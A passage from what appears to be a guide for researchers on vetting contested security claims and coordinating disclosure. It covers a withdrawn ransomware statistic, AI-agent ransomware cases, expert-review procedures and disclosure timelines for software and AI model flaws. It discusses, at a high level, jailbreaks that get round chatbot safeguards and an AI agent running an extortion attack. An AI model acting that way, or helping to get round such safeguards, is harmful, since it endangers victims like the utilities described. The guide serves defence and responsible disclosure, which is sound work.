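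The critics seem to have missed a more basic problem with the percentage. Siegel and colleagues give 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events. This is exactly the sum of the 2024 column in their own table of ten leading groups. Two of those groups, Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199), aren't on the paper's list of AI-enabled groups, and leaving them out gives the published result:

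(2,811 − 340 − 199) ÷ 2,811 = 2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

So the figure appears to be the share of ten ransomware groups' attacks that came from eight of them. It leaves out attacks by all other ransomware groups. The table's heading also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%. A statistician with no knowledge of ransomware would have asked what the 2,811 incidents included.

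The wording also became stronger within the paper. The body attributed the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", which might mean only that a gang once used a chatbot to translate an email. In the executive summary, AI "drives" 80% of the attacks. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was describing them as powered by AI. Authors can catch this by asking a reviewer to read the summary, put it away and write down the main claim from memory. If the reviewer's version is stronger than the evidence supports, the summary needs rewriting.

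MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a notice that it was updating it, and removed references to the paper from an article on its website. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel said the main points were that ransomware attackers increasingly use AI, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. A paper making those points would have been defensible, but a percentage with two decimal places was premature if the field still has to find a way to measure the use of AI. No revised version seems to have appeared by November 2026.

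The correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the number. TechRadar had run an uncritical story on the paper, and it later reported the withdrawal without updating or mentioning that story, according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*.

### An expert's reaction has a date

The critics were right about the 80.83% figure, but some also made much broader claims. Beaumont wrote in October 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and elsewhere that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Steve Handy, who manages an incident-response team, hadn't seen one either.

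The evidence available that autumn mostly supported them. The security company ESET thought it had found the first AI-powered ransomware used by criminals, but it was a university prototype, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. Gooding pointed to a 2025 report in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described criminals using AI for phishing emails and cloned voices. Investigators of real ransomware cases mostly found stolen passwords and unpatched software.

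In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware operation run by an AI agent, and named the operator JadePuffer. But a human had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and obtained the first credentials, as ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* explains. The agent did the rest, at one point going from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. It handled the extortion poorly. Nobody could have recovered the key it used to lock the data, even if the victim had paid, and the payment address in its ransom note appears to be one that online tutorials use as an example.

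Sysdig's attribution differs from the MIT Sloan paper's because it rests on evidence the agent left behind, which another analyst could examine and dispute. That evidence is mainly the running commentary that language models tend to write in their code and the speed at which the agent corrected its own failures. Later the same month, the operator returned to the same target with new ransomware built to destroy AI models and training data, according to Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026).

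A second case followed in November 2026. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reports that the security company Bitdefender investigated an attack on European schools carried out partly by a human and partly by an AI agent, the first of its kind the company had seen. Baciu thanks a colleague, Martin Zugec, for his help. This is probably the same Martin Zugec who complained during the MIT Sloan dispute about the industry's obsession with fictional threats. Helping with the investigation would be consistent with that complaint, since someone who demands evidence of AI in an attack is a good person to help look for it.

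Both reports come from companies that sell security, so they deserve some of the suspicion that Safe Security attracted. Even so, they are enough to contradict the critics' general claim that "it is not a thing", about nine months after it was made. The critics who said "I have never seen one" were describing their own experience, which remains good evidence about the period before October 2025.

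A handful of cases is far short of 80%, but a similar figure has already reappeared. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that AI was used in attacks on them. Victims often can't tell what software an attacker used. CBS News also wrote that attackers had used AI in more than eight out of ten attacks, but the figure is a share of victims, 69% of whom had suffered several successful attacks in a year. The expert CBS News interviewed about the report sits on the board of Semperis.

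Authors should ask reviewers to date their answers and to separate what they have seen from what they believe. An incident responder's caseload from last year is strong evidence about that year but weaker evidence about the present. If a paper takes ten months to appear, the authors should ask reviewers shortly before publication whether anything has changed.

### A procedure for contested claims

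Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, seldom report that anyone outside their team checked their main claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a Lancaster University pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine did include a substantive discussion of limitations, so most of the teams were willing to admit uncertainty.

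The pilot is too small to show how rare such checks are. When none of n papers contains an example, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is 1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²). For ten papers, this is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers reporting a check. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, despite arguing for more independent verification, and acknowledges that the pilot is no substitute for the full study, in which two people will code at least thirty. The result also calls for caution because other researchers usually replicate a result after it appears, so a paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Authors can, however, consult experts before publication and report having done so in the paper. The following procedure gets more out of consultation than sending round a draft with a request for comments.

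**Write one page for each contested claim.** The claim inventory already lists these claims. Each page should contain:

- the claim exactly as it appears in the draft
- the evidence, with the passage or result that supports it
- what the evidence doesn't cover
- the authors' confidence, as a percentage if possible
- what would change their minds.

The last item is the hardest and the most useful. If the authors can't think of anything that would change their minds, they will probably treat every objection as a misunderstanding. Writing the page can alone expose a bad claim. If Siegel and colleagues had filled one in, they would have had to write next to LockBit that the evidence was an advisory that doesn't mention AI. The hazard reviewer should see the pages first, as with the draft.

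**Reviewers should give written answers before any discussion.** Asking "Do you agree?" encourages a polite yes. It is more useful to ask whether the claim is true as written, what the best argument against it is, what the reviewer has seen personally and when, and what they would write instead. Reviewers should answer without seeing each other's replies. On a group call, the most senior person often speaks first and the others adjust, so the authors think five people agree when they have heard only one opinion. If a busy specialist will talk but won't write, an author can interview them alone and send them the notes to correct.

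Separate answers aren't always independent. Three reviewers who all read the same company's report last month may repeat its figure in good faith. If the authors ask each reviewer for the basis of their answer, they will see this and can treat the three answers as one piece of evidence.

**If a claim is a forecast, the authors should ask reviewers for a probability.** "Likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. The question should also specify the event, a deadline and a way to tell whether the event happened. Otherwise, reviewers can appear to disagree when they are only forecasting different events. The authors should report the median and the range of the answers. If five reviewers answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 14%, which none of them believes. The median is 3%, but the reviewer who said 60% may know something the others don't, so the authors should find out the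 reason for that answer before treating it as an outlier.

In a second round, the authors send everyone's reasons to all the reviewers, with the names removed, and the reviewers may revise their answers. This is a small version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without the pressures of a meeting. The reviewers should say what persuaded them. The authors learn something if a reviewer moves from 40% to 10% and mentions a fact they hadn't known, but a reviewer who moves without giving a reason may just have noticed that everyone else was lower, so the authors should keep the answers from both rounds. In a panel of five, people can sometimes guess who wrote what, so each reviewer should approve the wording of their own reasons before the authors pass them on.

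The authors should log every objection, with the date, the draft version, the reviewer's own words, and the authors' decision and reason. The rejected objections matter most, because critics are likely to raise them again after publication and the authors will want to remember why they weren't convinced. Showing reviewers their own entries also lets them clarify what they meant.

For a draft with five contested claims, this might take each reviewer two or three hours over both rounds. The authors will spend most of their time writing the pages.

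### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements will remain after the second round. Authors often respond by adding "although some experts disagree", which leaves out what the experts dispute. The right revision depends on the kind of disagreement.

| What the reviewers and authors disagree about | How to recognise it | What to do in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A record, source or test could settle it | Correct the claim, or remove it if nobody can find support |
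| Definitions | They agree on what happened in each case but count the cases differently | Put the definition next to the number, and give results under both definitions if possible |
| Threat models | They have different attackers, targets or defences in mind | State which ones the claim covers |
| Forecasts | They agree about the present but expect different things to happen | Give a probability, a date and the range of answers |
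| Values | They agree about the facts and the odds but want different things done | Keep the recommendation separate from the finding, and name what it would sacrifice |

Settling definitions first is usually quickest. In the ransomware dispute, Hutchins understood "used AI" to cover any use by the group for any purpose. Under that definition, a figure above 80% might well be true in a few years, once nearly every gang uses a chatbot for something, but it would still be useless to a company deciding what to defend against. If "used AI" means that AI carried out a substantial part of a particular attack, the total for 2024 may have been close to zero. The authors can ask a reviewer, "If we used your definition, would you still object?" If the reviewer says no, the authors can stop arguing about evidence.

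Experts who assume different threat models can easily seem to be disputing facts, because each can cite real cases. An incident responder who works for banks sees skilled gangs and well-funded defenders, while one who works for small towns sees old equipment and a part-time administrator. They may give opposite answers about how much a chatbot helps an intruder, and both may be right about their own clients.

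Differences in values matter mostly for policy recommendations. In the water-plant study, one reviewer might accept every finding and still think that a small company should spend its money on leaking pipes before worrying about intruders. More data on chatbots won't change that view. The authors can keep their recommendation, but they should mention the pipes, because managers who read the paper will be thinking about them.

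Authors also have an incentive to put objections in the wrong row, because an error of fact requires a correction and perhaps an apology, while a difference of opinion only requires a sentence acknowledging it. It helps to have the reviewer choose the row. If the reviewer says "fact" and the authors say "forecast", the authors should at least look for the record that the reviewer thinks would settle it.

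### How much structured judgement can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has tested methods like these on AI risk. Its 2025 study of biological risk surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute then asked them to suppose that AI models had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median rose to 1.5%. When they also assumed controls on buying synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on companies' AI models, the median fell to about 0.4%.

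Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggested that a model available in April 2025 had already done so. The specialists were badly wrong about AI progress, but this doesn't discredit their estimates of its consequences. The study could separate the two because it asked conditional questions. An author can do the same by asking a biologist, "If a model could do this, how much would the risk change?" and asking someone who follows AI models when that might happen.

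The probabilities are nearly impossible to check by waiting. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or 97%. At 1.5% a year, it is 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. A decade without one is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of five. An author who wants to learn who was right should also ask questions that will be settled soon, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by next summer.

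The institute has also studied whether debate brings people closer to agreement. In a 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity, with rewards for persuasive reasoning. The debate hardly reduced the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

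Critics of that result could reasonably say that large teams argue superficially, so the institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical read, discussed and forecast for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, but the answer was expected to close the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one.

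The participants found that much of their disagreement was about how soon a very bad outcome from AI might happen. The worried group put the chance of one within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Explaining this in a paper is much better than reporting two incompatible numbers.

These are hard cases, because the institute chose the 2023 participants for their disagreement and 2100 is a long way off. A narrow question about what real intruders do should shift estimates more, though the studies don't test that. Still, eight weeks of discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, so authors shouldn't expect a three-week review to end in agreement, and they shouldn't keep adding rounds until the reviewers give in. After two rounds, authors usually have the reviewers' reasons and can write them down.

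### One claim from first wording to last

The water-plant team's most contested claim, in its first wording, is:

> Within two years, criminal gangs will be able to carry out attacks on water supplies that only states can carry out today.

The authors give their confidence as 60% on the claim page. Their evidence is the time the chatbot saved their volunteers and the continuing improvement of models. They write that they would change their minds if real plants had an important obstacle that a chatbot doesn't help with, or if gangs had long had the necessary skill and not used it.

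The incident responder objects to "only states". She once investigated a gang that had reached a water company's control system and left without touching anything, apparently because it was looking for customers' payment details. She can't name the client, but she directs the authors to a published report of a similar case. She has found an error of fact. The authors had used "attacks" to mean cutting off the water, but the responder had reasonably taken it to include break-ins. They remove "only states" and define "attack".

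The engineer objects that the volunteers worked with no operator in the plant. At his company, an operator would notice strange readings and switch to manual control, probably within an hour. The disagreement is about the threat model, since the team assumed an empty building and the engineer assumes a night shift is on duty. Repeating the study with someone playing the operator would take four months, so the team decides to limit its claim to plants with no operator present.

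The sceptical academic objects to the forecast because she thinks gangs want money and hospitals pay faster than water companies. The authors reply that they predicted what gangs will be able to do, not what they will choose to do. She answers that nobody can observe an unused ability, so the prediction could never be shown to be wrong. They accept this and write a question whose answer can be checked: by 31 December 2028, will a criminal group without state support cut off water to at least 10,000 people for a day or more by interfering with a control system, according to a government agency?

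The developer's reviewer declines to answer because he knows about chatbots and not about gangs. The other four give these probabilities:

| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 2% | 3% | The responder's case showed that gangs do get in |
| Engineer | 4% | 4% | None |
| Incident responder | 15% | 15% | None |
| Former officer | 20% | 12% | He hadn't known that operators could take over manually |

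The authors reduce their own estimate to 15%. The remaining disagreement is mostly between the academic and the responder, who thinks that a gang might threaten a city's water precisely because the mayor couldn't afford to wait. No record would settle this, so the authors log it as a difference in forecasts. With the reviewers' permission to use their figures, they replace the original sentence with a paragraph:

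> In a simulated plant, volunteers with a chatbot finished in two thirds of the time taken by those without one. The simulation had no operators who could notice an intruder and switch to manual control, so we don't know whether a gang would save as much time at a real plant, or could interrupt the supply at all. We asked four specialists to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a criminal group without state support will interfere with a control system and cut off water to at least 10,000 people for a day or more. Their answers ranged from 3% to 15%, and ours is 15%. They disagreed mainly about whether gangs would choose this target when others may pay more readily.

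One author complains that no newspaper will quote the paragraph. The team then asks the academic to read it, put it away and write down the main claim. She writes, "A chatbot speeds up a break-in at a plant with nobody in it, and they aren't sure about the rest." The team decides this is fair and leaves the paragraph as it is.

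## Warning those who can fix the problem and setting a publication date

The water-plant team shouldn't wait for its last reviewer before telling the chatbot's developer about item 6 of the team's inventory, the class of request that the safeguards miss. The developer can close that gap, which stays open while the team debates the wording of a forecast. After telling the developer, the team has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Software researchers have had rules for this for over twenty-five years, and authors can borrow most of them.

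### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In the simplest case there is one finder and one vendor:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail to reproduce it and a proposed publication date.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and names someone to handle it. This is only a receipt, and the finder shouldn't take it as agreement.
3. The vendor tries to reproduce the flaw, and the two sides settle which versions it affects.
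4. The vendor prepares a fix and the finder checks it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has several times found that a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and both sides publish, jointly or separately.

A joint statement gives users a single account of the flaw and the remedy, but both sides have to agree on the wording. Researchers will usually do better to publish separately on an agreed day, because their paper covers much more than the flaw and they may want to say that the fix was late.

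If the two sides can't agree, or the vendor can't be reached, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case, then contacts the vendor and starts planning for publication. It can't make anyone write a patch, but it decides when to publish its own notice. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it negotiates the date with vendors where necessary and prints their statements even when they contradict its own assessment. It will also keep the finder's name from the vendor if the finder asks, which may matter to a researcher who broke a chatbot's terms of service.

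Coordinators disagree with some finders about how many people to tell. CERT/CC informs anyone it trusts who can help fix the problem, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The water-plant team could reasonably tell the developer everything and the water companies only what they need to protect themselves.

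### Why the finder sets a date at the start

For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). A vendor that controls the date has little reason to hurry, since its customers don't know they are at risk. A fixed deadline stops it from delaying indefinitely.

Vendors mostly meet such deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws in Project Zero's records from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. Project Zero set the policy and compiled these figures itself, and it had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. The vendors behind the 238 late fixes may have needed the extra two weeks, or they may have worked to the last date they thought they could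 get.

There is no standard period between warning and publication. CERT/CC has allowed 45 days since it announced that limit (CERT/CC, 2000), and says a shorter one would be hard for a large organisation to meet and wouldn't realistically help. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, leaves the period open by default. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter limits for reports made from 1 January 2027.

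| Who reports the flaw | Default period before publication | Room for more time |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | None, apart from rare exceptions for hardware |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable, especially if a standard has to change |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Usually 14 days, if the vendor is making progress |
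| VulnCheck | 120 days | None |
| OpenAI, policy of June 2025 | No default limit | Not applicable, though it may still choose to publish |

When attackers are already using a flaw, VulnCheck, Anthropic and Google cut the period to seven days, and CERT/CC may also publish early.

### Shorter periods in 2026

AI-assisted discovery has already led two of these organisations to change their rules. Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that this was "clearly insufficient". Attackers with language models find flaws faster and can work out how to exploit one from the patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days protected nobody. Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten that period in two stages (Help Net Security,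 *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026).

Anthropic followed on 16 November, cutting its disclosure deadline for serious bugs from 90 days to 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It still intends to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, although Project Zero had just abandoned that kind of delay as pointless.

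Both changes depend on the claim that undisclosed flaws no longer stay secret, which has some support. In April 2026, a contributor to the oss-sec mailing list reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same Linux kernel flaws during embargoes. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. At that rate, about twenty more people would find it during a 90-day embargo. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records fifteen times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

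None of this measures how often attackers find what researchers find. The shop is one case, probably an easy one, and Google would receive more duplicates if more people simply sent reports. The direction is fairly convincing, but nobody has shown that 30 days is better than 45.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also expected to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, and thought that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in. Marcus Hutchins, who criticised the MIT Sloan ransomware paper, warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that volunteer software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

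Project Zero used to defend its deadlines by arguing that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because turning its reports into a practical attack took substantial skill and effort. Language models have presumably reduced that effort too, which weakens this defence. Although secrecy now protects users less, publishing without a fix exposes them more, so a shorter deadline is a good idea only if vendors fix flaws faster. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, when it expected AI to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix.

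Authors who find an ordinary software flaw should treat 90 days as a generous limit between warning and publication, and propose 30 or 45 days if someone else could easily find the flaw with a chatbot.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, explains that they must report such a flaw through a single EU platform within 24 hours of learning about it. A laboratory demonstration isn't active exploitation, so most research findings won't trigger this duty. But an author who sends a manufacturer evidence of a real attack should expect the manufacturer to report it to public authorities within a day. The Act may not cover a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, which is another question for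 a lawyer.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

The first difficulty is finding where to send the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in the company's own systems, excludes adversarial testing of its models from the rules for ordinary security bugs. It directs reports of jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, to a separate user-safety address. An author who writes to the security team may therefore be told that the report is out of scope. This reply is not evidence against the finding, and the author should ask where to send it.

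**One flaw may affect many developers.** Models from different companies learn from similar data and use similar safeguards, so a method that works on one may work on others. The water-plant team should try a few harmless variants on other chatbots, where their terms allow it, and notify every affected developer on the same day. Otherwise, one company's public fix may show intruders what to try on its competitors. Under its policy for software flaws that affect many projects at once, Anthropic similarly aims to tell all the maintainers before the finding becomes public.

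A developer can't recall a model's weights (its trained parameters) after releasing them, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version. The developer can improve the next release, and companies that host the model can add filters, but an embargo can't protect anyone from copies on private computers.

**A fix may be partial.** A new safeguard often makes a request succeed less often, whereas a good software patch stops it from working at all. Suppose the team tries its prompts 60 times after the fix and every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 5% and the attempts were independent, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%). At that rate, an intruder who can retry freely would have about a 51% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The team and the developer should agree at the start what will count as fixed. It also helps to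 send enough examples to reproduce the problem and hold back a few to test the fix, because a developer can block the prompts it has seen without fixing the underlying problem.

Even Project Zero has struggled to decide when conventional software is fixed. It sometimes went back and forth with a vendor several times over one report, and it no longer lets whether it considers the software fixed affect its publication date.

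**The people at risk may not be the developer's customers.** If a chatbot helps someone break into a water plant, the attack harms the plant and the town, which may never have used the chatbot. The developer loses less from delay than a vendor whose own customers are exposed, so the authors shouldn't leave the developer to decide whether the water companies need a warning.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, proposed a system for reporting such flaws. It would include a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected developer. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had also argued that developers should have a way to disclose significant risks to each other.

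Parts of a shared system for reporting flaws now exist. Some developers accept reports about their models' behaviour, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities among themselves. In June 2026 about twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security team that gives important open-source projects a single disclosure process. But Akrites deals with software, and no comparable centre seems to be open to outsiders who find a flaw in several AI models, so for now authors have to email each developer separately.

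#### Comparing several systems

A paper that ranks models needs different treatment from a report of one defect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares how well eight downloadable models resist jailbreaks, and explains that a benchmark is a public claim about how systems perform relative to each other. A vendor can confirm a defect by reproducing it, but no single developer can confirm that its model is safer than a competitor's, because the comparison depends on which prompts are chosen and how the answers are scored. Publishing the prompts would let readers check the ranking, but it would also help attackers and let developers train their models on the prompts to get a better score.

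Maple and colleagues think developers should learn in general terms how their safeguards failed, but not see the test prompts. A software vendor would expect more detail than this, and Anthropic asks for enough to replicate a jailbreak. Both positions make sense, because a developer needs examples to repair a defect, but a benchmark stops working once developers have its questions. Authors who are both reporting a flaw and releasing a benchmark can send examples that aren't part of the scored test.

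MLCommons, the industry consortium that produces the benchmark, circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts before publishing. Developers could decline publication only if their licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This is a good model for advance notice because developers can correct mistakes but can't block publication just because they ranked poorly. Authors should record the exact version and test date for every system. If one developer fixes its model during the embargo, they can then add a note without rerunning the whole comparison.

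### A calendar worked back from a deadline

Suppose the water-plant team wants to submit its paper to a conference on Tuesday 1 June 2027 and post a preprint the same day. It has promised the developer a 90-day embargo and needs two weeks for reviewers and one for revision.

| Date | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Reports item 6 to the developer and proposes 1 June as the publication date |
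| 10 March | Writes again if nobody has acknowledged the report |
| 18 March | Asks a coordinator for help if there is still no reply |
| 11 May | Sends the draft to its reviewers, with a summary of the developer's response |
| 25 May | Collects comments and starts revising |
| 1 June | Submits the paper and posts the preprint, as the embargo ends |

The review takes place within the embargo, so the whole schedule takes 90 days. Finishing the full review and revision before contacting the developer would take 111 days, and the team would have to start by 10 February. The delay is rarely worthwhile, because the hazard reviewer can look at item 6 alone in a day or two and advise on the report, and the full panel can read the paper later.

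If the team doesn't find the flaw until 1 April, a 90-day embargo ends on 30 June. The team can still submit on 1 June if the conference keeps submissions confidential until at least the end of the month, but the preprint has to wait. The team should tell the developer about the submission and check whether the conference publishes titles or abstracts earlier. ICML later publishes the submitted version of accepted papers, so a team submitting there also has to remove anything hazardous before submitting, however long the embargo lasts.

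A two-week extension to the original schedule would move the preprint to 15 June without changing the submission date. Authors who choose a 45-day embargo can report the finding as late as 17 April, and those who choose 30 days can wait until 2 May. But they should send the report as soon as they have checked the finding, even if that is in March and a shorter embargo would let them wait.

### No reply, a dispute or a request for more time

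**No reply.** The embargo should run from the first attempt to make contact, as it does at CERT/CC, or a vendor could extend it by ignoring its email. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to take a report to an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, and to publish when the original period expires. Authors can do the same. If CERT/CC declines because the finding concerns a chatbot's answers and not its software, one of the public AI institutes may know someone at the company. A final notice might read:

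> We reported a weakness in your chatbot's safeguards on 3 March and wrote again on 10 March. We have asked CERT/CC to help us reach you. On 1 June, we plan to publish a paper that describes the type of weakness but leaves out the prompts. Please tell us by 18 May if publishing it would put anyone at risk, and what you would need to protect them.

If nobody has fixed the flaw by 1 June, the hazard reviewer should recheck the part of the paper with the prompts before the team posts it, since getting no reply doesn't make them safe to print.

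The developer may say that the flaw isn't real, isn't serious, or is intended behavior. If it says the flaw isn't real, the team can offer to reproduce it on a call or ask someone independent to try. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's judgment of how serious a flaw is, unless it has reason to make an exception, such as evidence of active exploitation. If a vendor says it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a bug nobody treats as a security problem doesn't need secrecy, and it says vendors now examine its reports more carefully as a result.

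That reasoning is too hasty for a finding about catastrophic misuse, because a developer can be wrong about the danger, and a water company would suffer for the mistake. After the refusal, the authors no longer have to wait for a fix, but they still have to decide whether the details could help an intruder. They can report that the developer disagrees, preferably in its own words, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements.

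If the developer requests more time, the authors should ask what it has done so far, what remains, and which day it will finish. Fourteen days is a reasonable extension if the answers are specific. Some problems justify a longer one. Google's Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic says it will agree a schedule with vendors for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. Still, by July 2025 Google had extended only 10 of 2,103 Project Zero deadlines in this way, not counting grace periods. If the developer makes a second request for the same reasons, it will probably make a third.

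Researchers can also offer to split the paper, releasing the main results on time and the sensitive passage later. This often settles the matter, because most of the paper doesn't concern the flaw.

### Findings that nobody can fix

Some findings have no vendor who can fix the problem. For example, a team may discover that a freely downloadable model is good at planning a certain kind of attack. The model is working correctly, and its developer can't change the copies that people already have.

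O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for such cases in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government, which would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare for the danger. One of their examples is an open-source biology tool that has become better at designing pathogens. Nobody can patch the tool, but a government that learns of the improvement early can follow the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

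The proposal built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress doesn't appear to have created the proposed coordinator. California now requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to a state office, but a researcher's finding about what a model can do wouldn't normally count as one. Authors therefore have to identify the defenders themselves.

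Researchers can start with the people who would suffer the attack and work back towards the attacker, asking at each step who could make it harder. For the water-plant team, that means water companies and their trade association, the makers of the control equipment, the government agency responsible for water security, and the companies that host the model. None of them can remove the capability, but a water company may still be able to disconnect a control system from the internet or put a second operator on the night shift without seeing the prompts.

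An embargo makes sense here if a named group will use the time for something. The Paraphrase Project, for example, waited to publish until companies had updated their DNA-screening tools. Before agreeing to an embargo, authors should write down who will do what, and by when. If they can't, the embargo has no purpose, and they have to choose between publishing the details now and leaving them out for good.

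An embargo also achieves little once the information is out. In May 2026 a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw in the kernel. Other people had found the same type of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. When this happens, defenders need an explanation and any temporary protection immediately, regardless of the original date. If attackers are already using a method that isn't public, authors should warn the likely victims the same day, but they needn't publish instructions that other attackers still lack.

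Researchers can often warn the public without revealing the method. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly listed the vendor, product and dates within about a week of reporting a flaw. Its *Reporting Transparency* page, for example, shows that it reported flaws in Apple's software on 30 October 2026 and would publish by 28 January 2027. Willis (2025) argues that this doesn't help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. The argument applies less well to a surprising finding about AI. If attackers don't yet believe that a chatbot can help with a certain step, an announcement that it can may be the most useful thing they learn, so the hazard reviewer should read the warning as carefully as the paper.

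## Deciding what to publish, restrict or leave out

Once the reviewers have answered and defenders have had time to act, the authors have to decide what to publish. Most items in an inventory are easy to decide on, but some are hard because readers need them to check a claim and an attacker could use them too. The Paraphrase Project, the biosecurity study that was held back while DNA companies updated their screening tools, is the best-documented attempt to publish such material responsibly.

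### The Paraphrase Project, 2023 to 2025

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences of concern that the software did not flag.

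Horvitz took a paper on the finding to the workshop that October. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he met Greg McKelvey there, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council. Horvitz recalls McKelvey telling him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz followed this informal advice.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names twelve contributors from eight organisations, including two DNA companies and RTX BBN, which makes screening software. Horvitz also asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle unknown flaws, and the group modelled its response on the emergency teams that coordinate software fixes.

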